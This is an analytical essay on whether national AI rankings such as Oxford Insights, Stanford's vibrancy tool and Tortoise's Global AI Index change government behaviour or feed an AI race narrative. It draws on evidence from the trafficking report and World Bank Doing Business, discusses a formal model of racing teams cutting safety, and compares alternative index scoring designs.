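Governments care what investors, voters and other governments think of them. The political scientists Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue in *Introduction: The Power of Global Performance Indicators* that public ratings of states influence governments mostly through repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputations.

Their earlier study, *Politics by Number* (2015), tests this on human trafficking. Since 2001, the US State Department has published a yearly report that sorts countries into three tiers by how hard their governments fight trafficking. Kelley and Simmons followed countries from 2000 to 2011 and recorded when each one criminalized all forms of trafficking. Among countries that had not yet done so, those in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law in a given year as those outside it.

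Kelley and Simmons accept that these statistics can't prove cause. American officials might have listed countries that were about to act anyway, which would exaggerate the report's effect. But the best predictors of being listed were the scale of trafficking and how much information was available, while a country's wealth, its trade with the United States and its American aid made no difference. Applying the result to AI raises a harder problem. From 2004 the United States tied the ratings to foreign aid, and although it rarely carried out the threat to withhold aid, publishers of AI rankings can't make such a threat at all.

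### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

Doing Business, a yearly World Bank report, is a closer parallel. The Bank scored most countries on how cheaply and quickly a firm could meet their regulations. It put its first data online in 2002 and published a full ranking in 2006. Its staff had argued in 2005 that a single rank creates pressure to reform, because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

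Many governments wanted to rise in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. For *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials from 26 countries discussing the ranking. In half of those countries, officials publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president wanted to move from 109th to 40th, and Vladimir Putin issued decrees in 2012 that set a goal of moving Russia from 120th to 20th by 2018. The sample can't show how common this was, because a government that ignored the ranking would not appear in it.

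More than 50 states went further and set up or designated committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They rose 11 places on average, while the others fell 13. Each of their reforms also raised their rank more, by about 1.03 places compared with 0.55. Doshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the committees chose reforms for their effect on the rank. That reading is reasonable, but governments decide whether to form a committee, and the keenest and best-organised ones may have been the most likely to do so.

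To look for an effect of the ranking itself, they tested whether the rules for starting a business in 134 countries improved faster once the full ranking came out. The table shows their estimates, converted to percentages.

| Measure | Fall from 2006 | Fall from 2006, allowing for a steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting a business | 11% | 5% |
| Number of procedures | 3% | 2% |
| Days needed | 8% | 3% |
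| Minimum capital | 10% | 0% |

These are immediate effects, which build up because most of one year's rules carry over to the next. The last column is the more demanding test, since governments everywhere were already cutting red tape. In that column, the figures for days and capital are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and those for cost and procedures fall just short of the usual 5 per cent significance level. The model also counts every country as ranked from 2006, so it has no unranked group for comparison. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest and point out that the Bank introduced its data, ratings and ranks one after another, which would make any sudden change harder to detect.

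Their experiment on investors gives cleaner evidence about one reason for governments to care about their rank. They recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States and gave them four facts about an unnamed emerging economy, including 7 per cent growth and 6 per cent inflation. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a control group was given no rank. Everyone then rated how likely they were to recommend investing, from 1 to 7.

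The group that heard "30th" scored 1.1 points higher than the group that heard "130th", mostly because the bad rank lowered scores. People who heard "130th" scored about a point lower than the control group, while those who heard "30th" scored only 0.15 higher, which could easily be chance. If investors treat AI ranks the same way, a government near the bottom of a ranking has more to gain by climbing than one near the top.

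The unnamed economy was India, whose government shaped policy around the ranking. Narendra Modi announced in 2014 that India would rise from 130th to 50th, and later set a target of 30th. About a month after the first announcement, the industry department published 46 proposals that matched the Bank's indicators almost item for item. Officials cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. The government also began ranking India's own states, and Modi's finance minister cited Bihar's 21st place to attack its chief minister in an election campaign. When India climbed 30 places to 100th, Modi devoted a major speech to the rise.

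Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that Modi would probably have cut regulations without any ranking, but they think the index influenced which ones he cut. Rankings may more often influence the choice of reforms than create the wish to reform.

A better rank also did not always mean that firms had an easier time. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison which found that the Bank's figures, which described the rules on paper, were largely unrelated to what firms reported in surveys. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in high-ranked ones.

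### Pressure on the people who keep the score

Governments can also pressure the people who calculate the rankings. Indian officials lobbied the Doing Business team for higher scores, and China led an effort to have the ranks dropped. In January 2018, Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government, then retracted the claim. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa thought a conspiracy was unlikely but still didn't find the numbers credible.

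In 2020, the World Bank suspended its Doing Business report after staff raised concerns about irregular data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, found that employees had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the offices of the Bank's leaders, while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. That edition ranked China 78th, and a recalculation put it 85th. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021.

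A difference of seven places was apparently worth the risk. The case also shows how a ranking's influence can make it less accurate, because governments that care more about their rank have more reason to try to sway the people who produce it.

### Investing for the index

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella and the Inter-American Development Bank, fears that AI rankings are distorting policy too. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares seven indexes, including those of Oxford Insights, Stanford, Tortoise Media and the International Monetary Fund. The average correlation between pairs is 0.47 for the five best-known indexes and 0.33 for all seven. At 0.47, one index accounts for only about 22 per cent of the variation in another.

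Some pairs of indexes agree much more closely than the averages suggest, and others much less. Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund have a correlation of 0.93, and Tortoise Media and Stanford have one of 0.88. Tortoise Media's index has almost no correlation (0.05) with the OECD's Going Digital index, which measures digital technology in general. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which concentrates on ethics and human rights, has a negative correlation (−0.44) with Stanford's vibrancy scores. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the indexes are designed to measure different things. Stanford's correlations also tend to be lower because it ranks a short list of mostly advanced countries, which are more alike. But Levy Yeyati found an average correlation of only 0.58 even among the parts of six indexes that are all supposed to measure innovation and research.

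Levy Yeyati blames five structural problems:

- The index makers disagree about what AI readiness is.
- They measure what is easy to count, so they miss innovation in informal businesses and work published in languages other than English.
- Their data lag behind the technology.
- They apply one yardstick to countries as different as Norway and Nigeria.
- Governments change their policies to suit the indexes, or "invest for the index", instead of meeting their own needs.

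Only the fifth problem concerns reactivity, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the correlations. Levy Yeyati suggests that good scores from the International Monetary Fund and from AGILE, an index of AI governance, strengthened the European Union's ambition to regulate AI, but the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before either index existed. Levy Yeyati also argues that Tortoise Media's index reinforces American policies that favour venture capital, although the United States had favoured venture capital for decades before the index was published.

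The United Arab Emirates is a more plausible example. Levy Yeyati writes that it created high-profile AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings, though a government that wanted an AI industry would do the same. Levy Yeyati adds in a footnote that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to be more visible to indexes such as Oxford Insights', even where the budgets to carry them out were negligible, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

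In March 2026, the Inter-American Development Bank published a revised version, *Are We Ready for AI?*, which lists "misalignment with systemic transformation" as the fifth problem instead of "political distortions". It warns that this misalignment "might" lead countries to invest in order to do well on the index. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

### AI ranks as targets and talking points

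There is better evidence that governments use AI ranks than that the ranks change what they do. According to Levy Yeyati, Saudi Arabia's national strategy for data and AI aims for a place among the "top 15 countries globally in AI" and among the top ten in an index of open data. Uzbekistan's government wants a top-50 place in the Oxford Insights index by 2030. Both governments had earlier tried to climb the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In 2006, King Abdullah wanted Saudi Arabia in its top ten by 2010. Uzbekistan had a Doing Business committee and was among the countries with the most reforms in the decade to 2020, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

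A target such as "top 15 in AI" doesn't commit a government to any particular ranking, and a country's place can vary widely from one ranking to another. Levy Yeyati calculated the gap between each country's best and worst places across the seven indexes. The gap is 4 places for the United States, 12 for the United Kingdom, 30 for Estonia, 31 for China and 61 for India.

India's ministers can cite either third place in Stanford's ranking of November 2025 or 27th place in the Oxford Insights index. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for information technology, cited Stanford's ranking when he rejected a description of India as a second-tier AI power. India had risen from fourth place in Stanford's ranking for 2023, but its score had fallen. If the score fell because the indicators changed, the rise in rank is just as hard to interpret.

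This freedom to choose probably weakens the pressure from any one AI ranking, because a government that does badly in one index can usually point to another that rates it better. That was harder with Doing Business, which had no serious rival. It received 65 per cent of the media mentions that Doshi and colleagues counted for eight indexes of the business environment between 2010 and 2017.

### When the ranks changed after the announcements

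Governments had already announced their places in the 2025 Oxford Insights index when the consultancy replaced the scores. Iida and colleagues note at the front of the January 2026 edition that it supersedes the December edition, but they give no reason there. China fell from sixth to eighth, and the Philippines rose from 49th to 43rd.

News reports in December celebrated the Philippines' rise of seven places since 2024. Within weeks, corrected scores raised it another six, though nothing in the country had changed. Uzbekistan's celebrated rise of eight places is only slightly larger than that correction. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to eighth, but the redesign of the index may account for some of the rise, and Iida and colleagues attribute it partly to growing evidence about what China can do.

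Oxford Insights deserves credit for publishing a correction, and there is no sign that any government asked for it. But it advises governments that it also ranks, which is the kind of conflict of interest the World Bank had. The World Bank ran a separate team to help countries with reforms based on its indicators, and the Doing Business team received more than 160 queries from governments in a single year. Oxford Insights' chief executive writes in the 2025 report that it has been a privilege to support many governments in working out how AI might serve their priorities. The index's advisory council includes an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme and a director of AI Singapore, a national programme in the country ranked seventh.

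None of this shows that clients or advisers get better scores. Outsiders could check by comparing the scores of countries whose governments have paid for advice with those of similar countries over several editions, but they would need a full list of those governments. A consultancy with a commercial interest in governments' goodwill would have good reason to publish such a list.

### From a target rank to a frontier model

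Governments cite AI rankings and set targets by them, but this doesn't show that a ranking has ever sped up the development of frontier AI. There are several reasons to expect rankings to affect frontier development less than Doing Business affected company registration.

A government can shorten a registration procedure itself, but it can't simply order a frontier model, because companies build those and their managers answer to customers and investors. A ranking could still affect these companies indirectly if ministers who wanted a higher place offered subsidies, cheap electricity or lighter rules, but showing this would require evidence that the ranking influenced the offer.

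The countries most likely to react are behind the frontier. Doshi and colleagues expect the strongest response from middle-ranking emerging economies, which have the most to gain from a better reputation with investors. The United States already comes first in all three main rankings, so it cannot climb higher. It might act to protect its lead, but American politicians have many other reasons to want one, such as military power and profits.

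China comes closer to what critics of the rankings fear, which is that a country building frontier AI will spend more on the areas where it scores poorly. An official at the state institute behind the Chinese index of AI innovation has named high-performance computing as a weakness. But the official's remark doesn't show that the score led to any spending, and Chinese leaders would know they were short of advanced chips without an index.

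Uzbekistan offers the clearest link between a target rank and computing power. Even if the ranking prompted the entire proposed $70 million expansion of its computing cluster, the enlarged cluster would cost $94 million in total, about one three-thousandth of American investment in AI in 2025. It might greatly help Uzbek universities and hospitals, but it would not noticeably affect frontier AI development.

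Researchers could test the effect more directly by copying the trafficking study. The Global AI Index has added countries since its first edition, so they could compare public spending on AI before and after a country joined. That comparison could mislead, because Tortoise Media began with countries that had already made AI a priority and would probably have spent more anyway. The Oxford Insights correction avoids that problem, since it moved countries up and down for reasons unrelated to their policies, but a shift of a few places may be too small for any finance ministry to notice.

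### Rankings that prompt safeguards

Rankings can lead governments to loosen or tighten regulation. Doing Business encouraged governments to remove rules, while the trafficking report encouraged them to pass laws that protect people. How a government tries to improve its rank depends on what the ranking counts and which points are easiest to gain.

In the Oxford Insights index, the easiest points to gain are often those for policy documents, such as strategies and principles. Switzerland would need 21 more points on AI Infrastructure to gain as much as it would from matching the American score on Policy Capacity.

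Such documents may not achieve much. Iida and colleagues find that many countries have a strategy but no dedicated money for AI, which fits Levy Yeyati's story about strategies written in English for foreign readers. But Kelley and Simmons studied whether countries passed trafficking laws, rather than whether they enforced them, partly because a law often makes enforcement possible and leads people to expect it. Similarly, if a government promises in its national AI strategy to monitor dangerous systems, a parliament or a newspaper could hold ministers to that promise.

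Governments also work on AI ethics and safety when no ranking rewards it. Levy Yeyati observes that Brazil and Chile have invested in ethical and rights-based frameworks for AI and received little international recognition. Britain founded its AI safety institute in 2023, two years before Oxford Insights introduced its Resilience pillar, so the pillar can't have been the reason. It might be a reason for later institutes. If so, official papers should contain evidence of it, as they did in India, where the industry department's proposals followed the World Bank's list.

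## Rankings and the idea of a national AI race

Rankings could also speed up AI development even if no government tries to climb them. Publishing a ranking every year may spread the race narrative, the idea that AI is a contest that one country will win by being first. A minister who believes this has a reason to hurry, whatever the country's rank.

The narrative of a race can spread even where no race exists. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), and a prize that goes mostly to the winner. The EA Forum's entry *AI race* adds that a race becomes dangerous when competitors can go faster by relaxing their precautions and the prize is big enough to tempt them to do so.

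Ordinary economic competition has no finish line. German and Japanese carmakers have competed for decades, and a company that loses customers one year can get them back the next. Much of the AI business works the same way. The idea of a race fits AI better if the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

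### Race language in the rankings

Tortoise Media openly presented AI as a race between countries. In its launch announcement for the 2024 Global AI Index, carried by Security Informed, it promised to reveal which countries were "pioneering the global AI race". Alexi Mostrous, an editor at the company, said the index showed "who's winning in AI, who's losing, and why".

Stanford has toned down the language it uses for its vibrancy tool. In 2022 it invited readers of the tool to see "who is leading the global AI race", according to Holland Michel (2023) in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*. Stanford HAI later described the tool, in *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, as offering "cross-country comparisons of AI vibrancy". But in its 2024 announcement, Stanford HAI still promised to explain America's "significant edge".

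Journalists tend to reintroduce the idea of a race when they cover the rankings. Quartz opened its report on the 2024 ranking by saying that the AI race is between countries as well as companies. The magazine Al Majalla headlined its article on the 2025 ranking *The global AI race heats up*, although the article describes a commanding American lead.

Oxford Insights has been the most uneasy about the idea of an AI race. In 2017, according to IoT Tech News, it named China, the United States, Russia and Canada as particular threats to Britain's first place. In 2019 it wrote that its purpose was "not to create or fuel a global race for AI", as quoted in Holyrood's *UK knocked off top spot in international AI ranking*. Holland Michel found that Oxford Insights had also admitted, in a 2019 methodology annex, that indices like its own risked creating such a race. The admission seems to be missing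 from the 2020 and 2021 editions.

Canada's International Development Research Centre, which supported Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index* (2019), asked in the report whether the use of AI would be a race to the top or to the bottom. It also praised a workshop in Nairobi where sixty experts drew up a shared plan for AI in sub-Saharan Africa. The *Government AI Readiness Index* warned that countries in the Global South could be "left behind". That is race language too, but the worry is that poorer countries will miss out on better public services. A country can catch up on public services without making others lose or coming close to the frontier of AI development.

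### Poor scorecards for a race

Holland Michel, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, reviewed national AI strategies, draft laws and technical literature and found that many of them assumed a race between states. Holland Michel gives two reasons to doubt this assumption. A company may profit from launching a product first, but a country with more AI than its neighbours does not necessarily gain a strategic advantage, because the systems still fail at critical tasks. The fear of falling behind a rival also becomes an argument for exempting companies from rules. Saudi Arabia's strategy, for example, aims for the "most welcoming legislation" for AI.

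The point about failures has weakened since 2023 because AI systems have become far more capable. The point about rules doesn't depend on how well AI works, and if anything it matters more when the systems are powerful.

Holland Michel argues that states check their progress in this race with indexes that measure it badly. Figures for public investment don't show what the money buys. The United States earmarked more than 80 per cent of its 2022 public AI investment for defence and security, a far higher share than Estonia. Counts of "AI players" give a leading research university and a tiny firm equal weight, and figures on skills rely on what people write about themselves on LinkedIn.

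Holland Michel's criticism of the 2021 Oxford Insights index understates how much a national AI strategy counted. Holland Michel describes the index as ten equally weighted indicators, with a strategy counting as much as internet use, but the ten items were groups containing 42 indicators in total. The yes-or-no question about a strategy was the only indicator in its group, which was one of four in the Government pillar. If scores were plain averages at every level, as in the 2024 edition, that question supplied a quarter of the pillar's one-third share of the total, or 8.3 points out of 100. Internet access would have counted for less because its group included other measures.

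A 2021 essay on the website of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that research on the state of AI, including CSET's own reports, keeps reinforcing the picture of a contest between nations. One of its examples is a comparison by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which set out to find "who is winning the AI race" and placed China ahead of the European Union. Yet the EU had 890 AI companies with at least a million dollars in funding, compared with China's 398. The essay also notes that Japan's share of the world's supercomputer power rose from under 8 per cent to over 24 per cent in a single year, so a lead on such a measure may not last.

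The essay treats AI as nearly borderless, with cheap raw materials and only one major limit on its spread, people's ability to learn. That part of the argument has aged badly, because frontier AI has since come to depend on huge numbers of advanced chips, which a government can withhold from a rival. But the essay is still right that counts of papers or start-ups don't show which country is ahead in anything that one country could win.

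### What AI rankings took from competitiveness rankings

In *Global indicators and AI policy*, Erkkilä (2023), a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, looked for the origins of this way of thinking in the material used to build seven indices. Four were established measures of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital, whose publishers had begun to present them as guides to the age of AI. The other three were new AI rankings.

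In the study, Erkkilä first listed the organisation behind every piece of data in each index and used network software to map the links. Erkkilä then compared how the indices turn ideas such as "readiness" into indicators, and finally examined the stories in the accompanying reports, which compare AI with the spinning jenny and the telegraph and advise countries to compete for talent.

The older indices overlap heavily. Ten organisations produce 87 per cent of the data in the three main rankings of competitiveness, innovation and talent, and the World Economic Forum alone produces 42 per cent. The new AI rankings copy much of their structure, though they vary in how much they say about AI itself:

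| AI ranking | Pieces of data | Share from companies | Content specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | 42 | 31% | 3 indicators |
| Global Cities AI Readiness Index | 34 | 32% | None |
| Global AI Index | 158 | 72% | Extensive, from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub |

The three AI indicators in the Oxford Insights index were whether a country had a national strategy, its number of AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars, and its number of AI research papers. Erkkilä concludes that the rankings present AI policy as a "race for talent and data" and leave little room for alternatives such as global regulation.

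In 2020 Oxford Insights tested one of those alternatives, a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries. The United States and Britain did poorly in it, though they were among the leaders of the main ranking. The consultancy left the measure out of the 2021 index and planned to publish it as a separate project. It said the difficulty was that many of the relevant values are hard to quantify and global data are scarce. That is probably true, but the omission meant that the main ranking continued to reward what was already easy to count.

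The study provides stronger evidence about the indices' contents than about their effects on policy. Erkkilä did not test whether officials who read them come to see AI as a race. The findings also give some reason to doubt that rankings speed up frontier AI development. In an index where only three of 42 indicators concern AI, a country could raise its rank by improving its internet access and civil service, which would not speed up the development of the most powerful models. This applies less to the Global AI Index, and not at all to Stanford's tool, which Erkkilä did not study and which consists mostly of AI-specific measures.

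### Why racing teams cut safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) explained why competitors might neglect safety even though they all fear a disaster. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

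A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all have chosen the same safety level. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

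(*s* × *e*) ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If all five took full precautions, each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.20. But a team that did so alone would mostly be giving up its chance to win.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader is safe from being overtaken if the runner-up would rather lose than take the risk needed to win. If the gap between them is *d* and the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up has to drop its own safety below *s* − *d* to win, so it can expect to gain at most *s* − *d*. If it holds back, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*). Holding back is at least as good when *s* is no more than *d* ÷ *e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level. The leader can therefore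 be careful when it is far ahead, but it cuts nearly all its precautions when a rival is close behind.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
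| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge usually raise the danger in this model. But if cutting corners matters much more than skill and enmity is moderate, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams, and both the importance of skill (*µ*) and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when teams know everyone's capability and 78 per cent when they know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger slightly when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the most risks and are less likely to win a bigger contest.

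The model simplifies a lot, including by assuming that there is one winner, that each team chooses its safety level only once, and that teams can't make deals or inspect rivals. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can change course between releases. The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, but the mechanism can arise wherever first place is valuable and precautions take time.

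### Whether a league table informs the racers

Even if knowledge of rivals adds to the danger, a national AI ranking is a poor source of the kind of knowledge in the model. The teams in the model are developers, whereas a country's score combines competing companies, universities, supercomputers and laws, so Google learns nothing about OpenAI from the US total. The figures are also old for such a fast-moving field. The ranking Stanford published in November 2024 used data for 2023. Developers can learn far more by testing each other's released models.

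A ranking may mislead countries about how close the race is. Stanford's 2025 update put America far ahead of China, although the two countries' best AI systems performed almost equally well on tests. In the model, a leader that trusted the vibrancy score would believe it had time for precautions, while one that looked at the tests would feel hurried. The vibrancy score would create less pressure to rush, but only because it is less accurate about frontier AI.

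Race language could do more harm by raising enmity. In the model, when five teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent. People who keep reading that their country is losing to China, or to America, may well come to resent the other side's success more. That is a guess, but an experiment could test it by showing people the same scores with and without the word "race".

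### Race talk where there may be no race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance, and about a greater chance of conflict. They saw some basis for the rhetoric, since companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But they wanted researchers to help find ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

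The race narrative can weaken safeguards even if the supposed rival isn't racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies use national security to justify what it calls a "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that states should minimise rules that might slow their own developers. A legislator who accepts this view will vote against a safety test because of what China might do, regardless of what China actually plans.

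Describing AI development as a race may also start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* provides a small piece of evidence. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark can't show how much Chinese policy changed, but it suggests how American talk of a race could weaken the case for caution in China.

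Whether China is racing is harder to settle. Transformer points out that AI+, China's main plan for the technology, never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a large state-led AGI project would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* stresses that China has a long-standing policy of quickly moving technologies such as AI from civilian firms to its armed forces.

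Competition over AI is clearly fierce. Even oiip's *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian study subtitled "The Race That Isn't One", describes states and firms using many policies to keep their advantage and deny it to competitors. The evidence that the Chinese state is sprinting towards AGI is much weaker. However, the Transformer article draws mostly on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two are not independent sources of scepticism.

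### Who spreads the narrative

The idea of a national AI race would exist without rankings. In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a remark that opens CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), and China announced its goal of global leadership in AI by 2030. Both statements came before the first Oxford Insights ranking, which was published in December 2017.

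Companies have used the idea of a national AI race to argue for policies they wanted. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg, questioned by the US Senate in 2018 after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules.

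Military planners and security officials had their own reasons. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible advantage.

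Transformer's account does not mention any country rankings. No clear case has turned up from 2025 or 2026 of an official citing a ranking as a reason to build frontier AI faster. India's minister at Davos cited Stanford's table only to defend the country's standing. Poland's 2020 AI policy aimed for the top ten of the Oxford Insights index, a target for a country well behind the frontier. Rankings may still make the narrative seem more factual to readers who have never heard of the commission or the lobbyists, but the people with the most influence over American policy had stronger motives and better-funded messages.

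### The argument that leading is safer

Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously want the United States to race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a group of democracies should scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits in return for becoming more democratic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy. The argument is that if somebody is going to build AGI soon and gain lasting power from it, it should be a government that voters can remove.

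The racing model offers some support, because a leader with a larger lead chooses more safety. But the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity (*d* ÷ *e*), so an effort that doubles both leaves safety unchanged. A lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.75, and so does a lead of 0.6 with an enmity of 0.8. Cutting off a rival's chips could plausibly increase both the lead and the enmity.

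A country can seek to lead in AI and still accept limits on it. Schmidt (2022) argued for a strategy that preserves American leadership while rivals explore limits on what AI can do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, considers whether the race or the uncertain period before AGI is the greater danger. Its contributors doubt that traditional arms control would work and suggest other arrangements, including an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

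People could also use a ranking to argue for slowing down, by pointing to America's wide lead in Stanford's table and saying that there is time for safety testing. But the table doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' best models, which weakens the argument.

Even a real national lead might not make developers more careful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the view that the race to AGI is, in practice, mainly between companies based in the United States. If that is right, how careful a company can be without falling behind depends on its lead over the next company, and both may count toward the same country's score.

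## Other ways to score countries

An index maker can change how a ranking treats safeguards without collecting new data. The table below applies several scoring designs to the pillar scores that Iida and colleagues publish for the United Arab Emirates, Austria and the United States. The figures are calculated using the weights inferred earlier.

| Design | UAE | Austria | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present weighted average | 69.9 | 69.7 | 88.4 |
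| Separate capability score | 65.6 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| Separate safeguards score | 60.8 | 84.1 | 80.8 |
| Weighted geometric average | 68.2 | 68.8 | 88.2 |
| Total capped at 60 if Resilience is below 50 | 60.0 | 69.7 | 88.4 |
| Points deducted if Resilience is below Development and Diffusion | 55.7 | 69.7 | 78.5 |

These designs change only the formula, with Governance and Resilience as rough stand-ins for safeguards.

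### Two scores instead of one

Publishing capability and safeguards separately stops a high score on one from making up for a low score on the other. In the table, the capability score is the plain average of the AI Infrastructure score and the Development and Diffusion score. The safeguards score is 60 per cent Governance and 40 per cent Resilience, which keeps their current relative weights. The United States comes first of 195 countries on capability but 14th on safeguards, behind Portugal and Poland, which the combined total doesn't show.

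The drawback of separate scores is that governments can quote whichever one suits them. The United States could advertise its first place, and Denmark could advertise its safeguards score of 92.4, the highest of any country. Separate scores also leave the capability table unchanged, so more computing power still earns more points.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a Beijing team led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, already gives 40 countries a separate safety score. It is based on six pillars, including safety institutions, laws, research and planning against existential risk. The United States comes first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7.

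The existential risk pillar comes closer than any other part of these indices to measuring preparation for a catastrophe. Government planning accounts for 60 per cent of its score, and the team found no such planning in any of the 40 countries. The other 40 per cent comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for companies' existential safety strategies, which ranged from D+ for Anthropic to F for Meta, xAI and Zhipu.

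A country with no graded company apparently can't earn any points on the existential safety pillar, while the United States earns some because it is home to a company with a D+. Peru, for example, scores lower than the United States because nobody there is building AI dangerous enough to be graded. The United States also tops the index even though its government scored zero for planning, so a safety score can hide a serious gap, as a readiness score can.

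### Multiplying instead of adding

A geometric average keeps a single total but makes a low score harder to offset. With the present weights as exponents, the formula is:

total = Policy Capacity^0.10 × Governance^0.15 × AI Infrastructure^0.25 × Public Sector Adoption^0.15 × Development and Diffusion^0.25 × Resilience^0.10

Austria overtakes the United Arab Emirates, but the change is small. Austria rises from 20th to 19th, and the Emirates fall from 19th to 22nd, behind Sweden and Italy. The United States' total hardly changes, because none of its pillar scores is very low.

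The effect is weak because Resilience has an exponent of only 0.10. Halving a country's Resilience would cut its total by 7 per cent (0.5^0.10 is about 0.93). One point on AI Infrastructure would offset about 1.5 points on Resilience for the Emirates and 2.1 for the United States, compared with 2.5 under the present average. The United States would lose first place to France if its Resilience fell below about 30, whereas at present it would have to fall below 3. This is an improvement, but a country with poor safeguards could still come first.

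Zeros cause a worse problem. Eighteen countries, including Bolivia and Madagascar, score 0.00 on Policy Capacity. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so having no plan for AI would drop Bolivia from 139th place to a tie for last, whatever its other scores. An index maker could replace the zeros with a small number, but using 10 instead of 1 would raise Bolivia's total by 26 per cent.

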